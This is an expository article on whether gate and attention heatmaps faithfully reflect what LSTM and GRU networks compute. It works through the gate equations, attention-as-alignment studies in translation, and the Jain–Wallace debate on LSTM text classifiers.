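# Do attention and gate visualisations show what recurrent neural networks compute?

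## Recurrent networks, gates, attention and the pictures drawn of them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one item at a time. At each step it combines the new item with the hidden state, a vector of numbers carried over from the previous step that summarises the sequence so far. Many translation and speech systems of the mid-2010s used recurrent networks. Research on these networks continues, partly because the computation they require grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

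A trained network has thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell how it works just by reading them, so researchers draw pictures. Most of these show either gates, which control how much of the memory passes from one step to the next, or attention weights, which set how much each step's hidden state counts in a later calculation. Many researchers have concluded from such pictures that a network retains information from far back in the text and discards words that do not matter. Whether a picture supports that conclusion depends first on which quantities the plotted numbers multiply.

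### From the simple network to gates

The simple recurrent network computes its hidden state $h_t$ at step $t$ from the current input $x_t$ (a vector standing for the current word) and the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, and the function tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that this design is limited because $U$ transforms the old state in the same way whatever word comes in. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) stresses that the unit also overwrites its whole content at every step. The network is hard to train on long texts because the error signal that corrects the weights has to travel back through every step, and it usually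 shrinks towards nothing on the way (the "vanishing gradient"), so the network learns very little from distant words.

Gates are the usual remedy. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry: 0 blocks the entry, 1 passes it whole, 0.3 passes 30% of it. The network computes each gate afresh at every step, using the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The best-known gated design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997. Besides the hidden state it keeps a separate memory vector, the cell state $c_t$:

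$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sign $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old cell state, so a high value keeps the memory, despite the gate's name. The input gate $i_t$ multiplies the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, which is the proposed new content. The output gate $o_t$ multiplies the squashed cell state to give the hidden state, which the rest of the network receives. An entry can therefore stay in the cell for many steps while an output gate near 0 hides it. Each gate acts on the entries of a vector, not on whole words, so in a layer with 500 cells "the forget gate" is 500 different numbers at every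 step.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative without a separate cell state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it. With bias terms added, its equations are:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$
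$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

The update gate $z_t$ multiplies the old state, and $1 - z_t$ multiplies the candidate. The reset gate $r_t$ also multiplies the old state, but only inside the candidate. Cho and colleagues write that a reset gate near 0 makes the hidden state ignore the old state and lets it "drop" irrelevant information. Under their equations, this holds only where the update gate is also low, because when $z_t$ is near 1 the old state is carried forward almost unchanged, whatever the value of $r_t$.

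Papers define the update gate in opposite ways. Three months after the GRU appeared, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) swapped $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ in the last line, and Chung and colleagues did the same. A plotted value of 0.95 can therefore mean that a unit keeps almost all of its old state or overwrites almost all of it, depending on the paper. Below, an update gate near 1 always keeps the old state, and values from papers with the opposite convention appear as $1 - z$.

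Each entry of a GRU's state takes in new content only to the extent that it discards the old, whereas an LSTM sets the two amounts independently. An LSTM's forget gate and input gate can therefore both be at 1, and the new content may then outweigh or cancel the old. In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) warn that a high average forget gate in their own LSTM plots does not show whether the network has preserved its state.

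### How much survives several steps

Suppose for a moment that an LSTM writes nothing new. Each step then multiplies the cell state by that step's forget gate, and after $n$ steps what remains of $c_t$ is

$$c_{t+n} = f_{t+n} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+2} \odot f_{t+1} \odot c_t .$$

The share of the memory that survives is a product, and products of numbers below 1 shrink fast. With a constant gate value $f$ the share is $f^n$:

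| Forget gate at every step | Left after 20 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

On a colour scale from 0 to 1, all four rows look much the same.

Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, turn the product into one number per unit, the forgetting time $T = -1/\ln f$, where $f$ is the value of the forget gate. After $T$ steps, the memory has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7. $T$ is 9.5 steps for a gate at 0.9 and about 100 for a gate at 0.99. Their derivation assumes that no input arrives after the starting point and that the hidden state feeds nothing back into the memory. Neither assumption holds for real text, so for trained networks they estimate $T$ from a unit's average forget gate over many test sequences.

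The average value of a forget gate can be badly misleading. Over 20 steps, a gate that stays at 0.95 keeps 36% of what was in the cell, while a gate that is at 1 for nineteen steps and 0 for one has the same average but erases all of it. The second pattern is what we would expect from a cell that holds something until the end of a clause and then clears it. Averaging over units can be just as misleading. In a language model whose forgetting times Mahto and colleagues fixed in advance, 80% of the units in the second layer had times below 20 steps and the rest ranged into the thousands. The model also predicted text slightly better than an ordinary LSTM, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 59.69 against 61.40 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Most of the gain came on rare words. So the spread of timescales seems to matter to performance,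 which a plot of gate values could not have established.

The exact product of the forget-gate values covers only the direct path through one cell entry. Information can also pass through the hidden state into the next step's candidate and be stored in a different entry, so the network may still hold it when the product is small. Even when the product is large, nothing downstream may use what the cell has kept. Combining the same multiplication with the input gates gives a weight for each earlier word. Mamba, a more recent recurrent architecture, also multiplies its old state by factors that depend on the input.

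### Attention over hidden states

Early translation networks had to squeeze a whole source sentence into one vector before producing the translation. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was why such networks did badly on long sentences, and they let the translating half of the network draw on the hidden states of all source positions instead. For each output word $i$ and source position $j$, a small neural network computes a score from the translator's own previous state $s_{i-1}$ and the source state $h_j$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the weights then form an average of the states:

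$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W_a s_{i-1} + U_a h_j)$$
$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$
$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Here $c_i$ is the averaged "context vector", not an LSTM's cell state. Three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This form is called additive attention because of the sum $W_a s_{i-1} + U_a h_j$. A text classifier produces no output words, so it has no $s_{i-1}$. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) explains that in this case a learned vector replaces $s_{i-1}$ or the term is dropped, and each position gets one weight instead of one per output word.

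Attention weights multiply hidden states, each of which can hold information about several words. Bahdanau and colleagues use a bidirectional network, which reads the sentence once forwards and once backwards and joins the two hidden states at each position. They describe each joined state as containing information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around its position. In "the film was not good", the state at "good" already includes information from "not", and the state at the full stop may summarise the entire sentence. A weight of 0.8 on the full stop could then mean that the classifier relies on every word in the sentence. Yet in the same section Bahdanau and colleagues treat $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that output word $i$ translates source word $j$. A heatmap has the words printed along its edge, so it is easy to read the weights as applying to words rather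 than states. Whether that reading is safe depends on how much the recurrent layer has mixed information between positions, which the attention weights don't show.

### The usual pictures and what people read in them

The attention heatmap is the most common of these pictures. It shows a grid or a line of text, with each cell or word shaded according to its attention weight. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) gives a typical interpretation. Its model builds several weighted averages of LSTM hidden states, and the summed weights are supposed to show which words the resulting vector takes into account and which ones it skips. But a word with no weight at its own position may still affect the average through its neighbours' hidden states.

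Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, popularised a different picture, which follows a single memory cell through a text. They coloured each character by the cell's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1, and found cells whose colour switches inside quotation marks or fades along a line. These are striking but selected examples. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017) objects that most cells are harder to interpret, and that their values often don't make clear which inputs matter for a given output.

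A gate trace plots the value of a gate, or an average over many gates, at each step of the sequence. With one row per cell, it becomes a heatmap. A saturation plot has no time axis. Karpathy and colleagues count how often each gate is above 0.9 and below 0.1, and plot the gate by those two fractions. They interpret a forget gate that is nearly always above 0.9 as a sign that its cell remembers its value for very long periods. The 0.9 threshold is too low to support that interpretation on its own. A gate held at 0.91 keeps about 15% of the memory after 20 steps and one held at 0.999 keeps 98%, but both appear at the same point on the plot.

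Such pictures usually support two claims, that the network retains information over long ranges and that it discards irrelevant words. Palangi, Deng and colleagues (2015) make the second claim in detail in *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. They trained an LSTM to match web search queries with the titles of pages that users had clicked on. They plotted the input gates of all 32 cells for the title "shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai discount and reservation" and saw low values at "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation", three words absent from the matching query "hotels in shanghai". They concluded that the network attenuates unimportant words.

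Two details of the same work are reasons not to take this at face value. Palangi and colleagues had removed the forget gate from their model, so nothing that entered the memory could fade from it; the network could at most keep some words out. They also analysed a bidirectional version of the network, taking the ten most active cells and counting how many changed sharply at each word. A word qualified as a keyword if more than four of the ten cells picked it out in both reading directions. "Discount" is the only word of the title that qualifies in their table, with five cells in one direction and seven in the other. One picture therefore shows the word as suppressed and the other shows it as the keyword. The two networks are not identical, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but looking more closely at either picture will not settle the matter.

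### Faithful and plausible explanations

People find the first picture convincing because "discount" seems irrelevant when someone searches for hotels in Shanghai. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that this reaction conflates. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

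Some of Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusions apply directly to gates and attention. People cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A heatmap is a claim about which inputs matter more than others, and researchers should try to refute it. It also assumes that inputs contribute independently of each other, which is false for a phrase like "not good", where "not" changes the effect of "good". Because every simplified account of a complicated model is wrong somewhere, Jacovi and Goldberg think it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

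One kind of test compares the picture with another measure of how much each input matters. Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in one input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) compute it as the absolute value of the derivative of the model's score with respect to each entry of a word's vector. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the experimenter removes one word and reruns the model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with both measures. They found that gradient and leave-one-out importance agreed with each other considerably better than leave-one-out importance agreed with attention.

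Neither measure is the truth about the model, however. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradients put all the importance on the second clause, yet the network classified the sentence as very negative, and it called the second clause on its own positive. It must have used the first clause, which the gradient map left blank. (The same work credits LSTM gates with filtering out less relevant words, but the evidence for that is again a map of gradients, not of gates.)

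Another test replaces the attention weights and leaves the rest of the trained network alone. The experimenter either shuffles the weights at random or searches for a very different set that keeps the prediction within a small margin of the original. If the prediction barely changes, other weights could also have produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), object that such a search treats each input separately. According to a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), they would retrain the network, because weights swapped in afterwards do not belong to any model that training produced.

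Erasure removes part of what the model works with and measures the effect on its decision. If a heatmap shows which words matter, removing the words with the highest weights should change the decision, and removing those with the lowest should not. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) extends erasure from words and phrases to single entries of word vectors and to hidden units. Switching off a unit, gate or other component and measuring the change in behaviour is usually called ablation. It tests whether the network uses the component, whereas a gate trace shows only whether the component is active. With either erasure or ablation, the network may behave oddly just because its training never included anything like the altered sentence or the missing component.

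The remaining approach is to build a task whose relevant inputs are known beforehand. Fan and colleagues place one informative token at each end of a long sequence, fill the space between with meaningless tokens, and set the correct label according to whether the two informative tokens are equal. Whatever its gates look like, a network that reliably labels new sequences of this kind must have carried the first token's identity to the end.

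## Attention as word alignment in recurrent translation

Translation is a good task for checking attention heatmaps, because people can mark by hand which source word each translated word comes from. The heatmaps also started in translation, when Bahdanau and colleagues printed four in 2014 to show how their system aligned English and French words.

In that system one recurrent network, the encoder, reads the English sentence and another, the decoder, writes the French, with attention linking the two. Bahdanau and colleagues trained it and the older single-vector design on the same 348 million words and compared them by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the attention system scored 26.75 and the older design 17.82. The older design's scores fell sharply as sentences grew longer, while the attention system's stayed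 steady even at 50 words or more. In one long test sentence, the older design translated "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" as the French for "based on his state of health", while the attention system translated it correctly.

The two also differed in their encoders. The new encoder read the sentence in both directions, with 1,000 units each way, while the old one had 1,000 units reading forwards, so some of the gain may come from that change. The benefit also had a limit. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that a larger English–Spanish system beat an older statistical system on sentences of up to about 60 tokens (words or pieces of words), but that its quality fell sharply above 80 tokens, where its translations were too short.

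### The English–French grids

Bahdanau and colleagues chose the sentence for one of the four grids and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Most of the weight lies along the diagonal because English and French have similar word order. Where the order differs, the weights leave the diagonal. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the weight jumps ahead to "Area" and then moves back one word at a time.

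Bahdanau and colleagues judged the grids by whether they matched intuition, which showed only that they were plausible. In one of their examples, "the man" becomes "l'homme", and a translator has to know the noun to choose "l'" over "le" or "la". They credit attention with solving this problem, and the grid does have weight on both "the" and "man" at this point. But their encoder also reads backwards, so the state at "the" already contains information about "man". The decoder might have chosen "l'" from that state alone, and we can't tell from the grid whether it did.

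### Checking the weights against word alignments

Koehn and Knowles compared the attention of trained University of Edinburgh systems, covering three language pairs in both directions, with the output of fast-align, a statistical tool that learns which words translate each other. For each output word, they checked whether the source word with the highest attention weight was the one fast-align had chosen. The two methods agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five of the six directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In the German sentence they print, every attention weight is off by one position.

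The German–English system nevertheless translated well, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the misalignment. The bidirectional encoder may be the reason, though nobody tested this in that system. Each of its states also carries information about neighbouring words, so a decoder can learn to get a word's content from the state beside it. German itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because other German–English networks have produced attention maps much closer to the correct alignment.

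One of these belongs to Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, who trained LSTM translators on 4.2 million sentence pairs and tested them on 508 pairs that people had aligned by hand. They measured the alignment error rate. If $A$ is the set of links read off the attention map, $S$ the links that the annotators marked as sure and $P$ the links they marked as sure or possible, then

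$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

and 0 means perfect agreement. Taking the most heavily weighted source word as the link, one translator had an error rate of 60%. A second, which fed the result of each attention step into the next, had 37%. GIZA++, a standard statistical alignment tool, had 31%. The second network also translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 against 23.85 on these sentences.

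The breakdown by part of speech suggests that closer alignment does not always make for better translation. In the better network, 73% of the attention for numbers and 68% for nouns fell on the aligned source words, compared with 49% for verbs, 45% for pronouns and 36% for particles such as "off" or "up". Yet the network predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average, and for verbs, poor alignment correlated only weakly with poor prediction. Much of the remaining attention for verbs went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb requires those other words.

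That goes further than their evidence. A weak correlation means that stray attention did little visible harm, which could be true whether it was useful or had no effect. Their account also has trouble with punctuation, which received 14% of the stray attention for verbs and 16% for nouns, the largest share of any category for nouns. A comma itself is unlikely to help translate a noun, though the hidden state at the comma might, because it summarises the words before it.

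### Correct alignment and actual use

An alignment score measures whether an attention map agrees with what a bilingual person would mark, not whether it agrees with what the network used to choose its words. The German–English system above had a map that was wrong almost everywhere as an alignment, but the map accurately showed the weighted average of states that the decoder received.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that attention weights cannot be a complete alignment, because the decoder computes them before it has chosen the next word. Suppose it could begin a translation with either "yesterday" or "he". These come from different source words, but the attention weights at that step are the same whichever one it outputs.

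They proposed a measure that does depend on the chosen word. It takes the gradient of the output word's probability with respect to the vector of a source word, and multiplies it by that vector:

$$\psi(s_i, t_j) = \frac{\partial p(t_j)}{\partial w_{s_i}} \cdot w_{s_i}$$

Here $w_{s_i}$ is the vector for source word $s_i$ and $t_j$ is the output word. A source word that makes the output word less likely can get a negative score. Because a gradient describes only very small changes, they also tried a smoothed version (SmoothGrad), which adds random noise to the word vectors 30 times and averages the results. They made trained LSTM translators reproduce human translations and compared each measure with human alignments. The table gives error rates in per cent:

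| Measure, LSTM translators | German to English | English to French | Romanian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 42.8 | 33.7 | 47.1 |
| Attention weights, smoothed | 47.3 | 35.4 | 50.7 |
| Gradient times word vector | 47.5 | 41.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient times word vector, smoothed | 31.4 | 27.2 | 40.4 |

The smoothed gradients beat attention in all six translation directions tested, while the unsmoothed gradients lost to it in all six. Smoothing the attention weights made them worse, so the noise alone doesn't explain the gain. *The elephant in the interpretability room* argues in general terms for using gradient-based and similar "saliency" methods instead of attention to find out which inputs mattered. Judging by these figures, whether that advice is sound depends heavily on the saliency method.

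The result shows that the LSTMs had learned more about word correspondence than their attention maps revealed. It doesn't show that smoothed gradients explain the models more faithfully, since they were still judged against human alignments. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment to benchmark saliency methods. They could not tell whether an error came from the translation model, the measure, or ambiguity about which link was correct.

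Finding out what a network used requires interfering with it. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2019) ranked the words of Chinese sentences by several measures, replaced the vectors of the top-ranked words with zeros, and recorded how far the BLEU score of the English translation fell. One of the systems tested was a recurrent translator of Bahdanau's design. Its score fell more when the removed words were chosen by integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, than when they were chosen by attention. Removing five words per sentence by integrated gradients cut the score by 64%. Attention was therefore the poorer guide to which words the translator depended on, at least for the sentence as a whole. The experiment did not test individual cells of the attention grid, which link one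 source word to one output word. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) ran a related test on an LSTM translator and found that the attention weights could be replaced without changing the output word for 68% of function words, such as "the", but only 21% of content words.

### How a network produces a diagonal

None of these tests explains how the weights come to lie where they do. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, approached this by splitting each hidden state into three parts:

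$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t$$

The positional part $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$ over many test sequences. The word part $\chi_x$ is the average of $h_t - \mu_t$ over all occurrences of the word $x$. The remainder $\Delta h_t$ is what is left after subtracting both parts from $h_t$, including any effect of the surrounding words. The attention score here is the dot product of a decoder state and an encoder state, which is simpler than Bahdanau's score. Since each state has three parts, the score is a sum of nine dot products, and one can measure which of them produce the attention map.

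The simplest task is to replace each letter with its place in the alphabet, so that B, A, C, A becomes 2, 1, 3, 1. A recurrent network with attention learned this task, and its attention map was nearly diagonal. Its encoder state is close to the sum of a positional part $\mu_t$ and a word part $\chi_x$, while its decoder state is close to only its own positional part. The positional and word parts are almost at right angles, so their dot products are near zero.

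At the third output, the decoder's state is roughly its positional part for step 3. Its product with the word part of any encoder state is about zero, so only the match between positions matters, and this is highest at position 3. Most of the weight therefore goes to position 3, and the decoder receives roughly $\mu_3 + \chi_C$. The output layer holds one vector for each possible number. The vector for "3" points in nearly the same direction as $\chi_C$, so "3" gets the highest score. If the third letter were A, the weights would be the same, but the decoder would receive $\chi_A$ in place of $\chi_C$ and the network would write "1".

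The map correctly shows where the content came from. The attention weights don't depend on the letters, and the network matches C with 3 only afterwards, in the output layer. But because the map has letters along one side and numbers along the other, it looks as though the network made that match in order to decide where to attend.

A network trained to sort letters into alphabetical order, by contrast, has to find each letter wherever it occurs. Aitken and colleagues found that the product of the positional parts was negligible in this network, and that the scores came mainly from the encoder's word part multiplied by the decoder's remainder. Given a list that is already in order, this network should also produce a diagonal map, indistinguishable from the first network's. Shuffling the letters would tell the two networks apart, because only the sorting network's map would change.

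On a harder task, in which short commands such as "run twice" become "RUN RUN", Aitken and colleagues compared the recurrent network with one that had position codes in place of recurrent connections. Both got at least 98% of the words right. For the second "RUN", the network without recurrence put its attention weight on "run", because only that word identified the verb to repeat. In the recurrent network, the state at "twice" already contained information about the verb and was much like the state for a second "run". Its attention tended to fall on the state at the end of a phrase, and several output words used the same state. A heatmap of the trained recurrent network therefore shows weight on "twice" when the information came from "run", a mismatch that the attention equations allow.

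The results were less clear for real translation. For English to French, on sentences of up to 15 tokens, none of the nine products dominated overall. In the recurrent network, the match between positions was the largest contribution only near the start of the sentence, where word positions in the two languages have had little chance to diverge. Subtracting the positional part removed 8% of the variation among the states belonging to a given word, compared with 90% in the command task. Position probably accounts for some of the diagonal in an English–French grid like those of 2014, but the simple explanation for the letter task does not apply here. Aitken and colleagues also did not examine bidirectional encoders, which Bahdanau's system had.

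### Retests on newer systems

These results concern a kind of translator that the field has largely stopped using. By 2019, He and colleagues already called the recurrent design conventional and described the Transformer, which relates positions through attention instead of recurrence, as the state of the art. The closest retests from 2025 and 2026 concern Transformers and speech systems, so they apply to recurrent networks only by analogy.

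The gap between correct alignment and actual use also appears in Transformers. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) examined a German–English system in which many output words had most of their attention on the full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. These are alignment mistakes, but the vectors that attention passed on from one or other of these tokens were close to zero. A high weight there therefore meant that the decoder took little from the source and relied on what it had already written, which makes sense for a word like "gentlemen" after "ladies and".

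Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested attention in systems that transcribe and translate speech. They masked parts of the audio, measured how much each output word's probabilities changed, and correlated these changes with the attention weights. They estimated that attention captured about 50% of the input's relevance. When they masked the encoder's states instead of the audio, the figure was 52–75% at best. This increase would be expected if the encoder mixes information between positions, but mixing evidently explains only part of the shortfall.

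Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) reported a better result for attention in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They extracted maps from trained Transformer translators by several methods and fed them into the attention layers of a smaller, untrained "student" network, reasoning that a better explanation should help the student more. Attention maps were among the three most helpful, ahead of integrated gradients, which had beaten attention in the 2019 word-removal test. But the two tests measure different things. Because the student receives the maps through its own attention layers, attention-like maps may simply be the easiest for it to use, and the most helpful maps were indeed those a Transformer could most easily learn to reproduce.

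## Swapping the attention weights of LSTM text classifiers

A text classifier gives one label for a whole text, so there is no word alignment to compare its attention weights with. Researchers have still shown the weights as heatmaps over film reviews and hospital notes, and presented the darkest words as the reason for the label. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace tested whether the weights support that reading. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, and in 2022 Bibal and colleagues listed more than two dozen further contributions to the debate.

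The main classifier in the dispute is a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention and one weight $\alpha_t$ per hidden state $h_t$. An output layer turns the weighted average of the states into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector. Jain and Wallace trained such classifiers on seven two-way tasks. Two involve classifying sentiment, in single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, with 19 words on average) and in whole reviews (IMDb, 179 words). Three others involve separating hockey from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups), business from world news (AG News), and tweets that mention a drug's side effects from tweets that don't. The last two involve detecting diabetes and telling acute from chronic anaemia in hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. Jain and Wallace also trained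 classifiers to answer questions about CNN articles and short artificial stories (bAbI), and to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). For comparison, they trained classifiers with no recurrence, which transform each word's vector separately before attention averages the results.

They expected that if a heatmap was faithful, its attention weights would rank the words in much the same order as other measures of importance, and very different weights would lead to a different prediction.

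### Measures of agreement and distance

To compare two rankings of the same words, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word of the pair first. With $n$ words, $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in the opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the rankings put 70% of the pairs in the same order and 30% in opposite orders. Every pair counts equally, so a disagreement over the order of "the" and "of" lowers tau as much as one over "brilliant" and "dull".

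Total variation distance measures how far a prediction has moved. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the labels:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

If a review goes from 90% positive and 10% negative to 85% and 15%, the distance is 0.05.

For the distance between two sets of attention weights they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set with the average of the two, $\bar{\alpha}$, by means of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$:

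$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha})$$

The divergence is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when they put all their weight on different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in a two-word text gives a divergence of 0.37.

### Attention, gradients and word removal

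The table gives the average tau for some of the tasks. Where a task has two numbers, they are the averages for its two labels.

| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no recurrence | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
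| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The average agreement between attention weights and gradients ranged across tasks from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the classifiers without recurrence. Jain and Wallace suspected the difference comes from the LSTM's hidden states, each of which can depend on every word in the text.

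The equations support them. Jain and Wallace computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed. Without recurrence, the vector $x_t$ of word $t$ then affects the output only through its own state, and with recurrence it can affect the output through all of them:

$$\text{no recurrence:}\quad \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} \propto \alpha_t\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \qquad\qquad \text{LSTM:}\quad \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} \propto \sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

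Without recurrence, the attention weight is a factor of the gradient, so the two rankings are likely to resemble each other. The high numbers in the middle column are partly due to this, so they are not independent evidence that attention explains the simpler classifiers. In the LSTM, a word with a weight near 0 can have a large gradient because it has influenced a neighbouring state whose weight is high. The contrast still suggests that the mismatch arises in the recurrent layer.

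Jain and Wallace acknowledged that noise can lower tau, because most words in a long text are irrelevant and their order may be more or less random. They answered that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance, yet that agreement was higher than attention's agreement with leave-one-out by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because gradients and word removal both measure a word's effect on the same output and so may agree even about the order of words with tiny effects. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the few most important words.

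### New weights in a trained classifier

To test the other property, Jain and Wallace computed the hidden states of a text, shuffled the attention weights among the positions and recalculated the prediction. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change. For many texts the change was small, even where one word had received most of the weight. In the diabetes task, however, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a great deal when the classifier had detected diabetes, probably because a few words in the summary are enough to identify the disease.

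Random shuffles might miss the most extreme alternatives, so they also searched for them. For each text, the search looks for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that are as far as possible from the original weights $\hat{\alpha}$ while the prediction stays almost the same:

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\big) \le \epsilon$$

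The margin $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance of 0.69. Alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one or two words held most of the original weight. Summaries that the classifier marked as diabetic were again the exception.

Jain and Wallace's main example is a review by someone who thought about leaving the cinema after 15 minutes and called the film "a waste of time". The classifier gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original heatmap highlights "waste" and the alternative highlights "was", but the prediction is 0.01 with both. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

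Strictly speaking, they can, since the state at "was" may also encode that the review is negative. If many of the states were similar, any set of weights would give nearly the same average. The example is therefore evidence against reading the weights as applying to words, but not against reading them as applying to states.

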